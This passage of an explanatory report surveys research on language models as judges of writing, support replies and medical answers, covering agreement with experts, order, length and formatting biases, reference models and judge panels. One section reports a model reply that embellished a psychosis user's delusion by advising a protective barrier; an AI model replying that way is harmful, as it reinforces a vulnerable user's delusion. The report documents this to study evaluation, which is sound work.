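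Those judges are now old, but a follow-up test is relevant to ranking models because it used stories written by models, as a benchmark of models does. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, one of the trained models picked the best and the worst, and 46 crowd workers compared the two. The workers preferred the story it ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance, although it had succeeded with stories written by people.

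Model judges do worse at matching an expert's verdict. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored fiction, poetry, advertising copy and other writing for creativity, style and emotional effect. The researchers first removed texts with factual or serious grammatical mistakes, so that a judge couldn't succeed by spotting errors. On the resulting 1,800 pairs, 14 model judges chose the annotators' favourite 53.9% of the time on average.

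Newer judges have done only a little better. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested several on 526 comparisons from the same dataset and found agreement of roughly 51% to 64%. GPT-5.2 reached 53%, close enough to guessing that the difference could be chance. A rubric raised its agreement to 57%, but made no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and slightly lowered GLM-5.1's agreement.

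Some of the labels may be close to random. Each pair needed two of three annotators to agree on the winner, but with only two options, two annotators will always agree unless someone calls a tie. Still, one small model trained to score answers matched 81.8% of the English labels, so the labels do contain a pattern, which most general-purpose judges missed.

A model judge that scores stories one at a time can also fail by giving them all the same score. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) asked 115 people to rate 200 short stories, half written by people and half by five language models, on 11 qualities from 1 to 5. The human raters found the two groups about equally creative, at 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI stories. The model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gave every AI story a 5 for creativity,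 so it could not have ranked the five models on that quality.

On the human stories, the rank correlation between the judge and the raters (Kendall's tau) was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Each story had only about two human ratings, so the averages were noisy, which would lower any judge's correlation with them. Llama 3.3 is also an old model. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the scores of 5, though.

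A model judge may match experts on some aspects of literary quality but not others. According to *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), model judges' scores for novelty predicted both experts' and crowd workers' preferences among passages. Their scores for pragmaticality (whether an unusual expression works in its context) predicted only the crowd workers' preferences.

There is less evidence on humour and persuasion. *Beyond Correctness* reports separate figures for funny and promotional writing, but only for seven reward models, which are models trained to score answers. On the English pairs, the best reward model matched the annotators on 73% of the funny pairs and 76% of the promotional ones, and the other six scored between 51% and 65%. These figures concern how well the writing pleased trained annotators, which may differ from how well an advertisement persuades its readers.

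### Research ideas, reports and summaries

Model judges come closer to experts on research writing. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities, including novelty and importance. The experts' scores correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.59 with GPT-6 Astra's. A weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43. Soundness was the hardest quality to judge. The experts agreed least on it, and GPT-6 Astra fell short of the experts.

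*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a larger advantage for the model judge on ten pairs of research reports, each judged by five experts. The judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, compared with 58% agreement between two experts. A judge that always sided with the majority of experts would show about the same gap. If 70% of experts favour one report, two of them agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a judge that picks the majority's choice agrees with 70% of them. The study has only 50 human judgements, and the 95% interval for the judge's agreement runs from 54% to 80%.

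Models can also agree with experts more than paid crowd workers do. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 agreed with experts much more than crowd workers did on whether a summary was coherent, consistent and relevant. On fluency, both the models and the crowd workers agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. A builder who replaces crowd workers with a model may therefore unintentionally change whose judgments the ratings reflect.

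Rubrics help more with research reports than with fiction. On 200 Chinese reports, Chen and colleagues found that a rubric raised GPT-5.2's agreement with experts from 47% to 71%, and GPT-4o mini's from 38% to 69%. (A judge's tie counts as a miss if the experts picked a winner, so a score below 50% doesn't mean the judge usually preferred the report the experts rejected.) Experts can list what a good report should cover, but it is much harder to describe what makes a story moving in terms that a judge can apply.

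### Emotional support and mental health

The council's high rank correlation is little evidence that a judge can mark a single supportive reply. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, argue that human ratings are only a weak standard for such replies, because the correlation between human raters levels off at about 0.45. Their judge-based scores correlated at about 0.40 with self-ratings included with a set of real support conversations. Many of those ratings were tied near the top of a five-point scale, and on a measure that handles ties properly the figure was only 0.15.

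Huang and colleagues tested the judges against one another. Rankings from five families of judges correlated at 0.47 to 0.63 individually and at about 0.84 as an ensemble. This shows that the rankings are repeatable, but judges with the same blind spot would also agree. They accept that their checks don't replace a study in which people use the same rubric.

One of their results shows how much the choice of criteria matters. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on holding back advice when a person may just want someone to listen. Its average over nine criteria was only 0.32 lower, so the difference barely showed in the overall score. An instruction to listen rather than solve the problem raised GPT-5's score by 3.46. The council's dilemmas all included a request for advice, so a reply that held it back would probably have lost.

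Narrow yes/no questions have worked better than broad ratings. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations …*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied how models reply to users with psychosis. They turned 16 clinical case descriptions into messages and collected replies from four models. With psychologists and psychiatrists, they wrote seven yes/no questions, such as whether a reply validates a delusion or fails to suggest professional help. Two people answered all seven for each of the 64 replies, agreeing with a kappa of 0.80, and settled their differences by discussion.

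Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a kappa of 0.75 against the settled answers, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi K2 0.56. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74. These are averages, and agreement varied widely between questions. Gemini matched the human answers perfectly on whether a reply failed to recommend professional help, but the majority vote reached only 0.34 on whether it embellished the delusion. The judges were therefore poor at recognising embellishment, which is a real danger. For example, one user in the study claimed the power to grant wishes and described being hunted by green shadows, and Llama advised the user to put up a "physical or metaphysical" protective barrier.

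Reese and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study by Park and colleagues, which found very little agreement between model judges and people on mental health. They suspect that the earlier study's 10-point scale and broad criteria caused this. Their own study changed the scale and the criteria but also covered a different condition, so it can't show which change helped. Its two raters had no clinical training. Every message came from a user with symptoms, so the study also can't show how the judges would treat messages from anyone else.

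The questions also reflect expert decisions. One question treats challenging a delusion as a fault, although clinical guidance that the researchers cite encourages patients to re-evaluate their beliefs. A chatbot may well need to be more careful than a therapist, but agreement between judges and raters can't settle that, because it shows only that both applied the same rule.

### Medicine

HealthBench, a test of medical answers, uses a model to mark each reply against a rubric written for that prompt. Bedi and colleagues had a panel of three models mark a wide range of medical tasks, and Reese and colleagues report that the panel agreed with clinicians more than clinicians agreed with each other. Siding with the majority of clinicians would be enough to produce this result, so it supports using the panel for similar marking but doesn't show that the panel has better medical judgement.

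Model judges do poorly on less concrete medical questions. Chen and colleagues also used 180 comparisons in which experts had judged which clinical review offered more insight. Qwen3-32B agreed with the experts 57% of the time, GLM-5.1 51% and GPT-5.2 41%. Adding a rubric lowered agreement to 53%, 48% and 39%, respectively. A model that can check a reply against a list of points may still be unable to recognise an insightful review.

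### Topics on which people are divided

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on topics where people disagree and no verdict is right. Each topic had two possible stances, and models were used to answer open questions, judge and debate. The models could give a nuanced account of both sides in open answers, but tended to take a stance as judges and debaters.

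A model can therefore describe a disagreement in one role and hide it in another. Debaters are expected to take a side, but one-sidedness matters more in judges because their verdicts go into a ranking. If people split 60/40 on a question and a judge always picks the majority side, the benchmark records a clear win, and a developer who trains on the judge's verdicts teaches the next model that the other 40% are wrong. Letting the judge declare a tie only partly helps, since a tie can also mean that everyone finds the answers equally good. Asking the judge to estimate what percentage of people would prefer each answer distinguishes the two cases, but the estimates still need to be checked against people's actual preferences.

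### Why judges choose different winners

Two judges may disagree because they perceive different qualities in the answers or because they give those qualities different weight. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, tried to separate these causes, which they call perception and prioritisation. They had 21 models judge 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Each model picked an overall winner and also chose which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth or factual accuracy. The models judged one attribute at a time and saw the answers in both orders. These attribute comparisons took 182.7 million calls to the models.

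They then estimated how much each attribute counted for each judge:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇

Here d is +1 if the judge finds more of an attribute in A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if it gives no stable answer. Each w is the weight of an attribute, and b is a constant. Suppose two judges agree that reply A to Sarah is more cautious and reply B more empathetic, and that b is zero. If one judge gives caution a weight of 1.5 and empathy 0.5, x is 1 and it chooses A 73% of the time. If the other gives caution 0.5 and empathy 1.5, x is −1 and it chooses A 27% of the time.

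The real judges often behaved like this pair. When two of them chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer found the first more insightful.

The 85.9% figure excludes the two smallest judges, which chose whichever answer came second about 80% of the time. It also counts only comparisons on which each judge gave the same answer in both orders, about 22% of the total. With a single reading of each attribute, the figure falls to 69.5%. Over all pairs, single readings of attributes agreed no more often than overall verdicts did (76.5% against 76.7%). When two judges both find a clear difference, they usually agree on its direction, but they often disagree about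 whether a difference exists.

Other results support the view that priorities matter. Each judge's weights were stable when the researchers estimated them from different halves of the data, but the weights differed between judges. For example, Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy more than correctness. Some pairs of judges agreed on all the attributes (at least 20) for which both had a stable answer, but still chose different winners 14.5% of the time.

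Another test, however, gives a reason not to attribute all disagreement between judges to their priorities. The researchers tried to predict a judge's choices after replacing either its weights or its attribute readings with another judge's. Replacing the weights lowered the accuracy of the predictions by 2.3 percentage points, and replacing the readings lowered it by 8.3, though the researchers warn that the two changes aren't comparable in size.

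If judges disagree partly because they weight attributes differently, changing a judge's attribute weights should bring it closer to a chosen standard. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute readings and fitted new weights to the reference labels of each dataset. On pairs held back for testing, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. The average gain was 3.99 points without one dataset whose labels were unusually easy to predict from differences in style. With 256 labels from each dataset, fitting new weights worked better than retraining the model for all four judges tested, but with all the labels, retraining worked better for three of the four.

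The improvement means only that the judges agreed more often with whoever supplied the labels. Always choosing the longer answer matches 79% of the labels in one dataset and 27% in another. Reading the answers more carefully won't settle which dataset is right about length, or whether empathy should outweigh caution in a reply to Sarah. Somebody has to decide these questions, and if the builder doesn't, the results will depend on the judge's existing tendencies.

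Factual accuracy is the exception. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time and on which had the more correct final answer 66.0% of the time, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. New weights can account for differences in taste, but they can't correct a judge's factual mistakes. If a supportive reply names a helpline, someone has to check that the number works.

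### Deciding who should judge

A small trial can show what kind of task a builder has. Ten people from the intended audience and a few experts judge the same 40 items. At three minutes an item and €9 an hour, the audience's judgments cost €180. If every item splits the audience in the same proportion, an 82% agreement rate between pairs of people corresponds to a 90/10 split, 68% to 80/20 and 52% to 60/40. Results for a single item are less reliable, because ten people will split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 18% of the time on an item that divides the whole audience 60/40.

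| What the trial shows | Who should judge |
|---|---|
| Most items split 80/20 or more unevenly, experts and audience agree, and a few yes/no questions cover what matters | A model judge, with people checking a sample |
| Experts agree with one another but not with the audience, and the task needs their standard | Experts, with a model only for questions on which it has matched them |
| Raters disagree about a fact | Nobody by vote; someone checks a reliable source |
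| Raters understand the question in the same way but remain divided | No single winner; the benchmark gives the percentages or a separate ranking for each group |
| The answer is for one particular user | That user, or a judge fitted to the user's earlier choices |

One benchmark may need several of these arrangements. For replies to users with psychosis, a model can check whether each reply recommends professional help, while clinicians decide whether it reinforces a delusion. For the two replies to Sarah, the benchmark should record that 60% of readers preferred involving her parents and 40% preferred going to the teacher.

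## Wording the comparison and removing order and length effects

A builder who wants a model to judge replies to Sarah still has to decide whether it will score each reply separately or choose between two. The builder also decides whether the judge can declare a tie, say how strongly it prefers the winner, or explain its reasoning before deciding, and whether it sees the replies in one order or both. Each of these settings can change the verdict even when the replies stay the same.

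### Scores, pairs and rubrics

Strong judges tend to do better when they choose between two answers, while small ones often do better when they score each answer separately. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested both formats on pairs whose better answer was known from human labels. On RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 such pairs, GPT-4o found the better answer 90.5% of the time by choosing and 88.0% by scoring. Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained as a judge, reached 81.6% on MT-Bench by scoring and 75.4% by choosing.

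Scores often fail to separate close answers. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o gave both answers the same mark in 17% of RewardBench pairs, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 35%. Some of the lost information is recoverable, because a model assigns a probability to every possible mark before it prints one. Suppose a judge's probabilities for two replies to Sarah are these:

| | Mark of 6 | Mark of 7 | Mark of 8 | Most likely mark | Average mark |
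|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 15% | 45% | 40% | 7 | 7.25 |
| Reply B | 40% | 45% | 15% | 7 | 6.75 |

The printed marks are equal, but A has the higher average. Using the average was more accurate in 92 of the 120 cases that Wang and colleagues tested. The average can be calculated only if the model's provider reveals the probabilities.

The two formats can also produce different winners. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave 13 judges 650 questions with six answers each. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, and one model wrote all six in the hard set. GPT-5-Chat's scores and its direct choices favoured the same answer in 78% of easy pairs but 42% of hard ones. Tied scores probably explain part of the drop, since they can't match a clear choice.

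A rubric doesn't remove order effects. Picking a mark from a list of described levels is a form of multiple choice, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that six judges favoured options partly because of their position in the list. It proposes rearranging the list so that every mark appears equally often in every position.

### Allowing ties

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that a tie option, which lets a judge mark two replies as equally good, can make the judge less consistent. Four judges compared summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, seeing every pair in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, swapping the summaries reversed their preference in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

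The researchers then let the judges answer "equal". Conflicts between the two orders became more common in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. Often a judge called a pair equal in one order and picked a winner in the other. In one layout, DeepSeek V3.1 answered "equal" for only one pair in 1,200, but its conflicts rose from 53% to 70%, so offering a tie had changed its other choices.

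The tie option worked better when judges compared the summaries on four separate criteria and wrote an analysis before deciding. The analysis and the tie option together cut conflicts by 44% to 65%. But the judges then called 51% to 67% of comparisons equal in both orders, and picked the same winner twice in only 9% to 29%. If a fifth of comparisons produce a winner, 100 dilemmas yield 20 clear results, so a benchmark needs many more dilemmas to separate similar models. The study had no human raters, so we don't know whether people would also have found those summaries equal.

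### The council's calibration exercise

Zhao and colleagues tested several of these settings before running the Language Model Council. They used replies to Leah's story from Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, plus a deliberately generic reply that only offered sympathy. Each judge saw the same comparison ten times in each order, five times with the standard prompt and five with a slightly reworded one. They also varied whether judges could declare a tie and whether they could indicate how strongly they preferred a reply, and they tried three temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is).

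Verdicts were most consistent at temperature 0, although only 13 of the 20 judges were fully consistent. Gemini 1.0 Pro, the least consistent, gave its most common verdict 75% of the time. Some of the variation may come from rewording the prompts, since the measure combined both wordings. Neither a low temperature nor repeated runs reduce a judge's built-in bias.

Offering degrees of preference had a larger drawback. When the judges simply chose between the two replies, they picked the same winner in both orders 91% of the time. With "much better" and "slightly better" as separate options, the figure fell to 80%. The measure ignored changes of degree, so the drop means the judges switched winners more often. The researchers used degrees anyway, partly to match Arena-Hard, an earlier benchmark with a model judge, and partly to give strong preferences more weight. They also left out ties so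 that the judges had to pick a winner.

In the council's ranking, a strong preference counts as three wins, so a model that wins six comparisons slightly and loses three badly falls behind, nine to six. This is reasonable if "much better" means the same thing to every judge, but judges differed widely in how often they chose it. Claude 3 Opus expressed a strong preference only 0.1% of the time, yet it separated more pairs of contestants than any judge except Mistral Large. Across the council, judges that expressed strong preferences more often tended to separate fewer pairs.

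Measuring how strongly a judge prefers one answer may not improve a ranking much. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared 20 models in every pairing. Using the strength of the judge's preferences, instead of only which answer won, raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.844 to just 0.854.

The calibration exercise was too small to predict how the judges would behave in the main run. Seventeen of the 20 judges had an order consistency of exactly 50% or 100%, as one would expect with so few pairs. Qwen-1.5-32B scored 100% in the exercise and 23.5% in the main run, while Mistral Large went from 50% to 72.5%. A builder would learn more by testing each judge on 100 pairs of real answers to different dilemmas, with each pair shown in both orders. That would measure the judge's consistency to within about ten percentage points.

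### Reasoning before the verdict

Zhao and colleagues had the council's judges explain their reasoning before voting because other benchmarks did and because they wanted to study the explanations. They didn't test whether explaining first improved the verdicts.

Reasoning seems to help judges choose between two answers more than it helps them give scores. Wang and colleagues found that judges scored more accurately without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. After writing an explanation, a judge puts nearly all its probability on one score, so averaging across the possible scores no longer adds information. Reasoning improved choices between two answers in almost every case, and small judges depended on it. Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75% to 33% without reasoning.

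Feng and colleagues also found that most judges became less consistent when they had to answer immediately, though a few of the strongest did well or even improved on the hard set. These tests used mostly general questions, many of which had right answers. For a dilemma like Sarah's, the best reason to ask for an explanation may be that a person can read it and see which considerations the judge gave the most weight.

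### One order or both

In the council's main run, the average judge kept its preference after a swap only 49.2% of the time. Here is how a single comparison between a contestant, X, and the reference model, Qwen-1.5-32B, can fail:

| | Shown first | Shown second | Verdict | Vote goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | X | Qwen | First slightly better | X |
| Second run | Qwen | X | First slightly better | Qwen |

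The judge preferred the reply shown first in both runs, so each reply won once and the council counts the result as a tie. If the second verdict had been "second slightly better", X would have won both runs.

Ties of this kind pull every score towards 50. Suppose two judges prefer X in 80% of the comparisons on which they are consistent. One is consistent 75% of the time, close to Claude 3 Opus's rate, and gives X a score of 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 50 = 72.5. The other is consistent 38% of the time, close to GPT-4 Turbo's rate, and gives X a score of 61.4. The second judge's scores are closer together, which makes contestants harder to separate. In the council's data, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 54 points with all votes and 81 with only the consistent ones.

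A judge that tossed a coin would be consistent half the time, about as often as the average council member. But its errors would be split evenly between the two positions, and most of the council's were not:

| Judge | Chose the first reply in both orders | Chose the second in both orders | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.0% | 2.5% | 38.5% |
| Qwen-1.5-32B | 75.5% | 1.0% | 23.5% |
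| Qwen-1.5-72B | 0.4% | 72.7% | 26.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.2% | 16.2% | 74.6% |
| Average judge | 30.0% | 20.9% | 49.2% |

The two Qwen models are biased in opposite directions, so a builder can't infer one model's bias from another's in the same family. A judge's bias can also change direction with the layout of the prompt. When Zarei and colleagues put the article before the summaries, DeepSeek V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second for 1%. With the article at the end, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

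Order bias persists in newer models, but its size varies widely. In a test on summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the summary shown second in both orders 794 times and the one shown first in both orders once. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 68 and 38.

Running both orders doubles the number of judgments. Showing each pair once in a random order also balances the positions over many dilemmas, but it can't reveal which verdicts depended on the order. Counting conflicting verdicts as a tie can lower accuracy when one answer really is better. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive, Soumik found that this rule lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62%. The rule is safer on subjective tasks, where a conflict often means the answers are close in quality.

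### Why one study found almost no position bias

Soumik measured position bias in five judges as the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second, which gives a score from −1 to 1. The study found a bias of at most 0.04. This seems to contradict the council's results, where GPT-4 Turbo's bias would be about 0.57 on the same scale.

Much of the difference probably comes from the test material. Soumik gave the judges two identical answers and allowed a tie, so they only had to detect that the texts were the same. The council's judges compared different replies and had to pick one. Zheng and colleagues had already found in 2023 that their judges always declared a tie between identical answers, but that most favoured the first of two similar ones.

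Soumik's judges were also mostly newer than the council's, and newer models may be less biased. But this can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o took part in both studies (perhaps in different versions), and in the council it chose the first reply in both orders 47.5% of the time. Soumik's results on MT-Bench also show that order still mattered. When verdicts that conflicted between the two orders were counted as ties, GPT-4o's share of ties rose from 4% to 21%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3% to 14%. These results don't separate the effects of identical answers, the tie option and newer models, but a score near zero on identical answers doesn't justify judging real answers in only one order.

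### Testing a judge's consistency

Feng and colleagues proposed two measures of a judge's consistency that need no human labels. Each judge compared all 15 pairs among the six answers to each question, in both orders, and gave 19,500 verdicts in total.

- Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes after a swap. A judge that changes its verdict on three of the 15 pairs scores 0.2.
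- Weak total order violation is the smallest number of a judge's 30 verdicts on a question that would have to change to produce a coherent ranking, with ties allowed. It also catches circles, as when a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

| Judge | Instability, easy set | Instability, hard set | Changes needed, easy set | Changes needed, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.09 | 4.08 |
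| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.160 | 0.460 | 2.49 | 7.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.41 | 8.87 |
| People | 0.145 | 0.332 | 2.24 | 6.52 |

The second measure adds little to the first. Every pair that fails the swap needs at least one change, so GPT-5-Chat's instability on the hard set already accounts for 0.436 × 15 = 6.54 of its 6.70 changes. Circles are rare by comparison. Zarei and colleagues likewise found circles in at most 1.7% of the sets of three summaries that a judge had compared consistently. This mildly supports using the Bradley-Terry model, although preferences between models can still form a circle when a benchmark combines verdicts from many questions.

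The human figures are not directly comparable with the models'. Different people judged the two orders, so the scores mix the effect of order with ordinary disagreement. Feng and colleagues see these scores as evidence that human labels are an unreliable standard. But disagreement between people on a subjective task isn't a mistake, whereas if a judge contradicts itself when the replies are swapped, the builder learns nothing about which reply it prefers.

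The researchers suspect that judges change their criteria from one pair to the next, for instance rewarding caution in one comparison and warmth in another, so they had each judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair. Instability fell by 16.1%, and the number of changes needed fell by 11.0%. The judge still chooses the criteria, so a builder should read the rubric before relying on it.

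### Choosing the reference model

Zhao and colleagues compared every model with a single opponent, and first chose the June 2023 version of GPT-4. In a trial with 5% of the data, the other models beat it so often that the leaders' scores were hard to tell apart. The researchers attributed its losses to its short replies, which averaged 173 words.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a weak reference makes strong contestants harder to tell apart. Two contestants with strengths of 9 and 19 would win 90% and 95% of comparisons against a reference of strength 1, a gap of five points. Against a reference of strength 13, they would win 41% and 59%, a gap of 18 points. With 100 dilemmas, the first gap is about 1.3 times its standard error and the second about 2.7 times, so only the second is clear evidence of a difference.

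The replacement, Qwen-1.5-32B, separated the leaders much better but may have helped the larger Qwen-1.5-110B rank first. The researchers call this possible advantage over a smaller or older model from the same family "successor bias". If the two models write similar replies, for example, the larger model's may look like improved versions of the smaller model's.

Qwen-1.5-72B's score in the council's ranking is evidence against a general family advantage. The model is also larger than the reference model, but it scored only 48.7 against it. It might have scored even lower against a different opponent, though, so this result doesn't rule out a family advantage.

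Repeating the test with reference models from other companies would help show whether successor bias explains Qwen-1.5-110B's lead. Bias would be the likely cause if the model led only when its sibling was the reference. Each extra reference model would require another 76,000 judgements with the full council.

Random pairings would require no more comparisons than the original design. The council made 1,900 comparisons before counting judges and orders, and every contestant except the reference appeared in 100 of them. Spreading the same number evenly over all 190 pairs of models would put each contestant in 190 comparisons, and Qwen-1.5-110B would face each other model in its family about ten times. A builder could fit the Bradley-Terry model without those matches, then check whether Qwen-1.5-110B won more of them than the fit predicted. Twenty matches would reveal only a large advantage,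 so the builder might add more within the family.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared rankings based on one reference model with rankings from all possible pairs, and found that the choice of reference mattered about as much as the choice of judge. It recommends avoiding a single reference where possible, for instance when comparing only two or three models. To reduce the number of comparisons, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes replacing all-pairs comparison with a Swiss-style tournament, in which models mostly face others of similar standing.

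### Length

The four lowest-ranked models in the council all averaged fewer than 200 words per reply, although the prompt allowed 250. To measure the effect of length, Zhao and colleagues calculated R², the share of the variation in models' scores that a straight-line relationship with average length accounts for:

| | All 20 models | The 16 models averaging over 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| Average judge | 0.502 | 0.158 |
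| All council votes pooled | 0.545 | 0.125 |
| Pooled, consistent votes only | 0.347 | 0.106 |

The researchers conclude that length hardly mattered among models that used the space available. But those 16 models averaged between 207 and 236 words, a range narrow enough to hide most length effects. An R² of 0.125 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, and with 16 models the 95% interval is roughly −0.17 to 0.72. The four models that wrote short responses may also have earned their low scores, since a 115-word response may leave out useful advice.

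Small differences in length can go with large differences in preference. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, although winners averaged only 13 or 14 words more than losers. Asking for a set length didn't solve the problem, because only 7% to 60% of first drafts, depending on the model, came within 10% of the target. A program then counted the words and sent each draft back until it was close enough. This reduced the average gap to about one word, and the longer summary then won 57% of the time.

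Requiring every response to be the same length suits summaries better than emotional support, where stopping at the right point may be part of the skill. If every reply to Sarah must be 230 words, the test no longer measures that skill.

Judges also differ in how length affects their choices. Soumik paired 50 short answers with versions nearly three times as long that added elaboration but no new facts. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive values mean the judge preferred the longer answer, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.24. GPT-4o scored −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter answers, at −0.12. All five nearly always preferred a complete answer to one with the end cut off, so they could recognise when extra length was useful.

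### Formatting

Formatting had a stronger effect than length on most of Soumik's judges. He gave them the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold text. The preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. If there were no ties, 0.76 would mean that the judge chose markdown 88% of the time.

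To check whether people also prefer markdown, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97%. Two readers are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is large.

The averages overstate the problem for creative writing, where the scores were 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero for Claude and −0.45 for GPT-4o, each based on 20 pairs. On maths, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time. The study included no emotional dilemmas, and scores for advice could fall anywhere between those for creative writing and maths. In the council's trial, GPT-4o's numbered list for Leah might have benefited from a preference for structure that many judges share.

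A builder can ask every contestant for plain prose, or strip the formatting before judging. Either choice can change the quality of a reply, since a list might help Sarah see her options or make the reply feel cold. Judging a sample of replies both with and without formatting would show whether formatting affects the ranking.

### Combining the corrections

Soumik tested nine methods, including a plain prompt as a baseline. The most successful combined a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and judging each pair of answers in both orders. It raised agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no clear gain. On LLMBar, the same method lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%.

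The combined method also changed how the judges responded to length. Claude's score on the padded answers went from −0.12 to 0.14 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to 0.28, so both now leaned towards the longer version. Anyone who adds a rubric and reasoning to make a judge more consistent should therefore repeat the length test with the new prompt.

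## Choosing how many judges and which ones

Better prompts remove only part of a judge's bias. If one model tends to reward cautious advice to Sarah and another tends to reward warmth, combining their verdicts may cancel out some of the remaining bias. This works only if the models make different mistakes, and recent studies have found that their mistakes overlap heavily.

### Three small judges against GPT-4

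In early 2024, most researchers who used a model as a judge chose GPT-4, which was expensive. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) tested a panel of three cheaper models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers, who worked at Cohere, chose models from different companies so that no single company's bias would dominate.

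In the first test, each judge read a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. The panel's verdict was the most common one. The table shows each judge's kappa with human annotators on three sets of questions:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
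| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel agreed with the annotators more than GPT-4 did on every set. It narrowly beat all its members on two sets and came just behind Haiku on the third. Much of GPT-4's weakness came from its prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725, which closed over 70% of its gap with the panel.

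The second test was closer to a subjective task. The judges compared answers to 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, and the researchers averaged the judges' scores. The panel's ranking of the models had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 with the Arena's own ranking, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4's. If the ranking covered nine models, as these values suggest, the panel ordered four of the 36 pairs differently from the Arena, and GPT-4 ordered six differently.

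The panel's saving was much clearer than its gain in accuracy. Per million tokens (words or parts of words), the three small models together cost $1.25 for input and $4.25 for output, while GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30, which made the panel seven to eight times cheaper.

### Condorcet's theorem

The mathematical argument for panels dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published what is now called the jury theorem. It concerns a group voting on a question with one right answer and one wrong one. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters make their mistakes independently, the group's accuracy rises with its size and approaches 100%.

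The table gives the chance that the majority is right when the judges are independent:

| Each judge is right | 1 judge | 3 judges | 9 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 70% | 78% | 90% |
| 54% of the time | 54% | 56% | 60% |
| 40% of the time | 40% | 35% | 27% |

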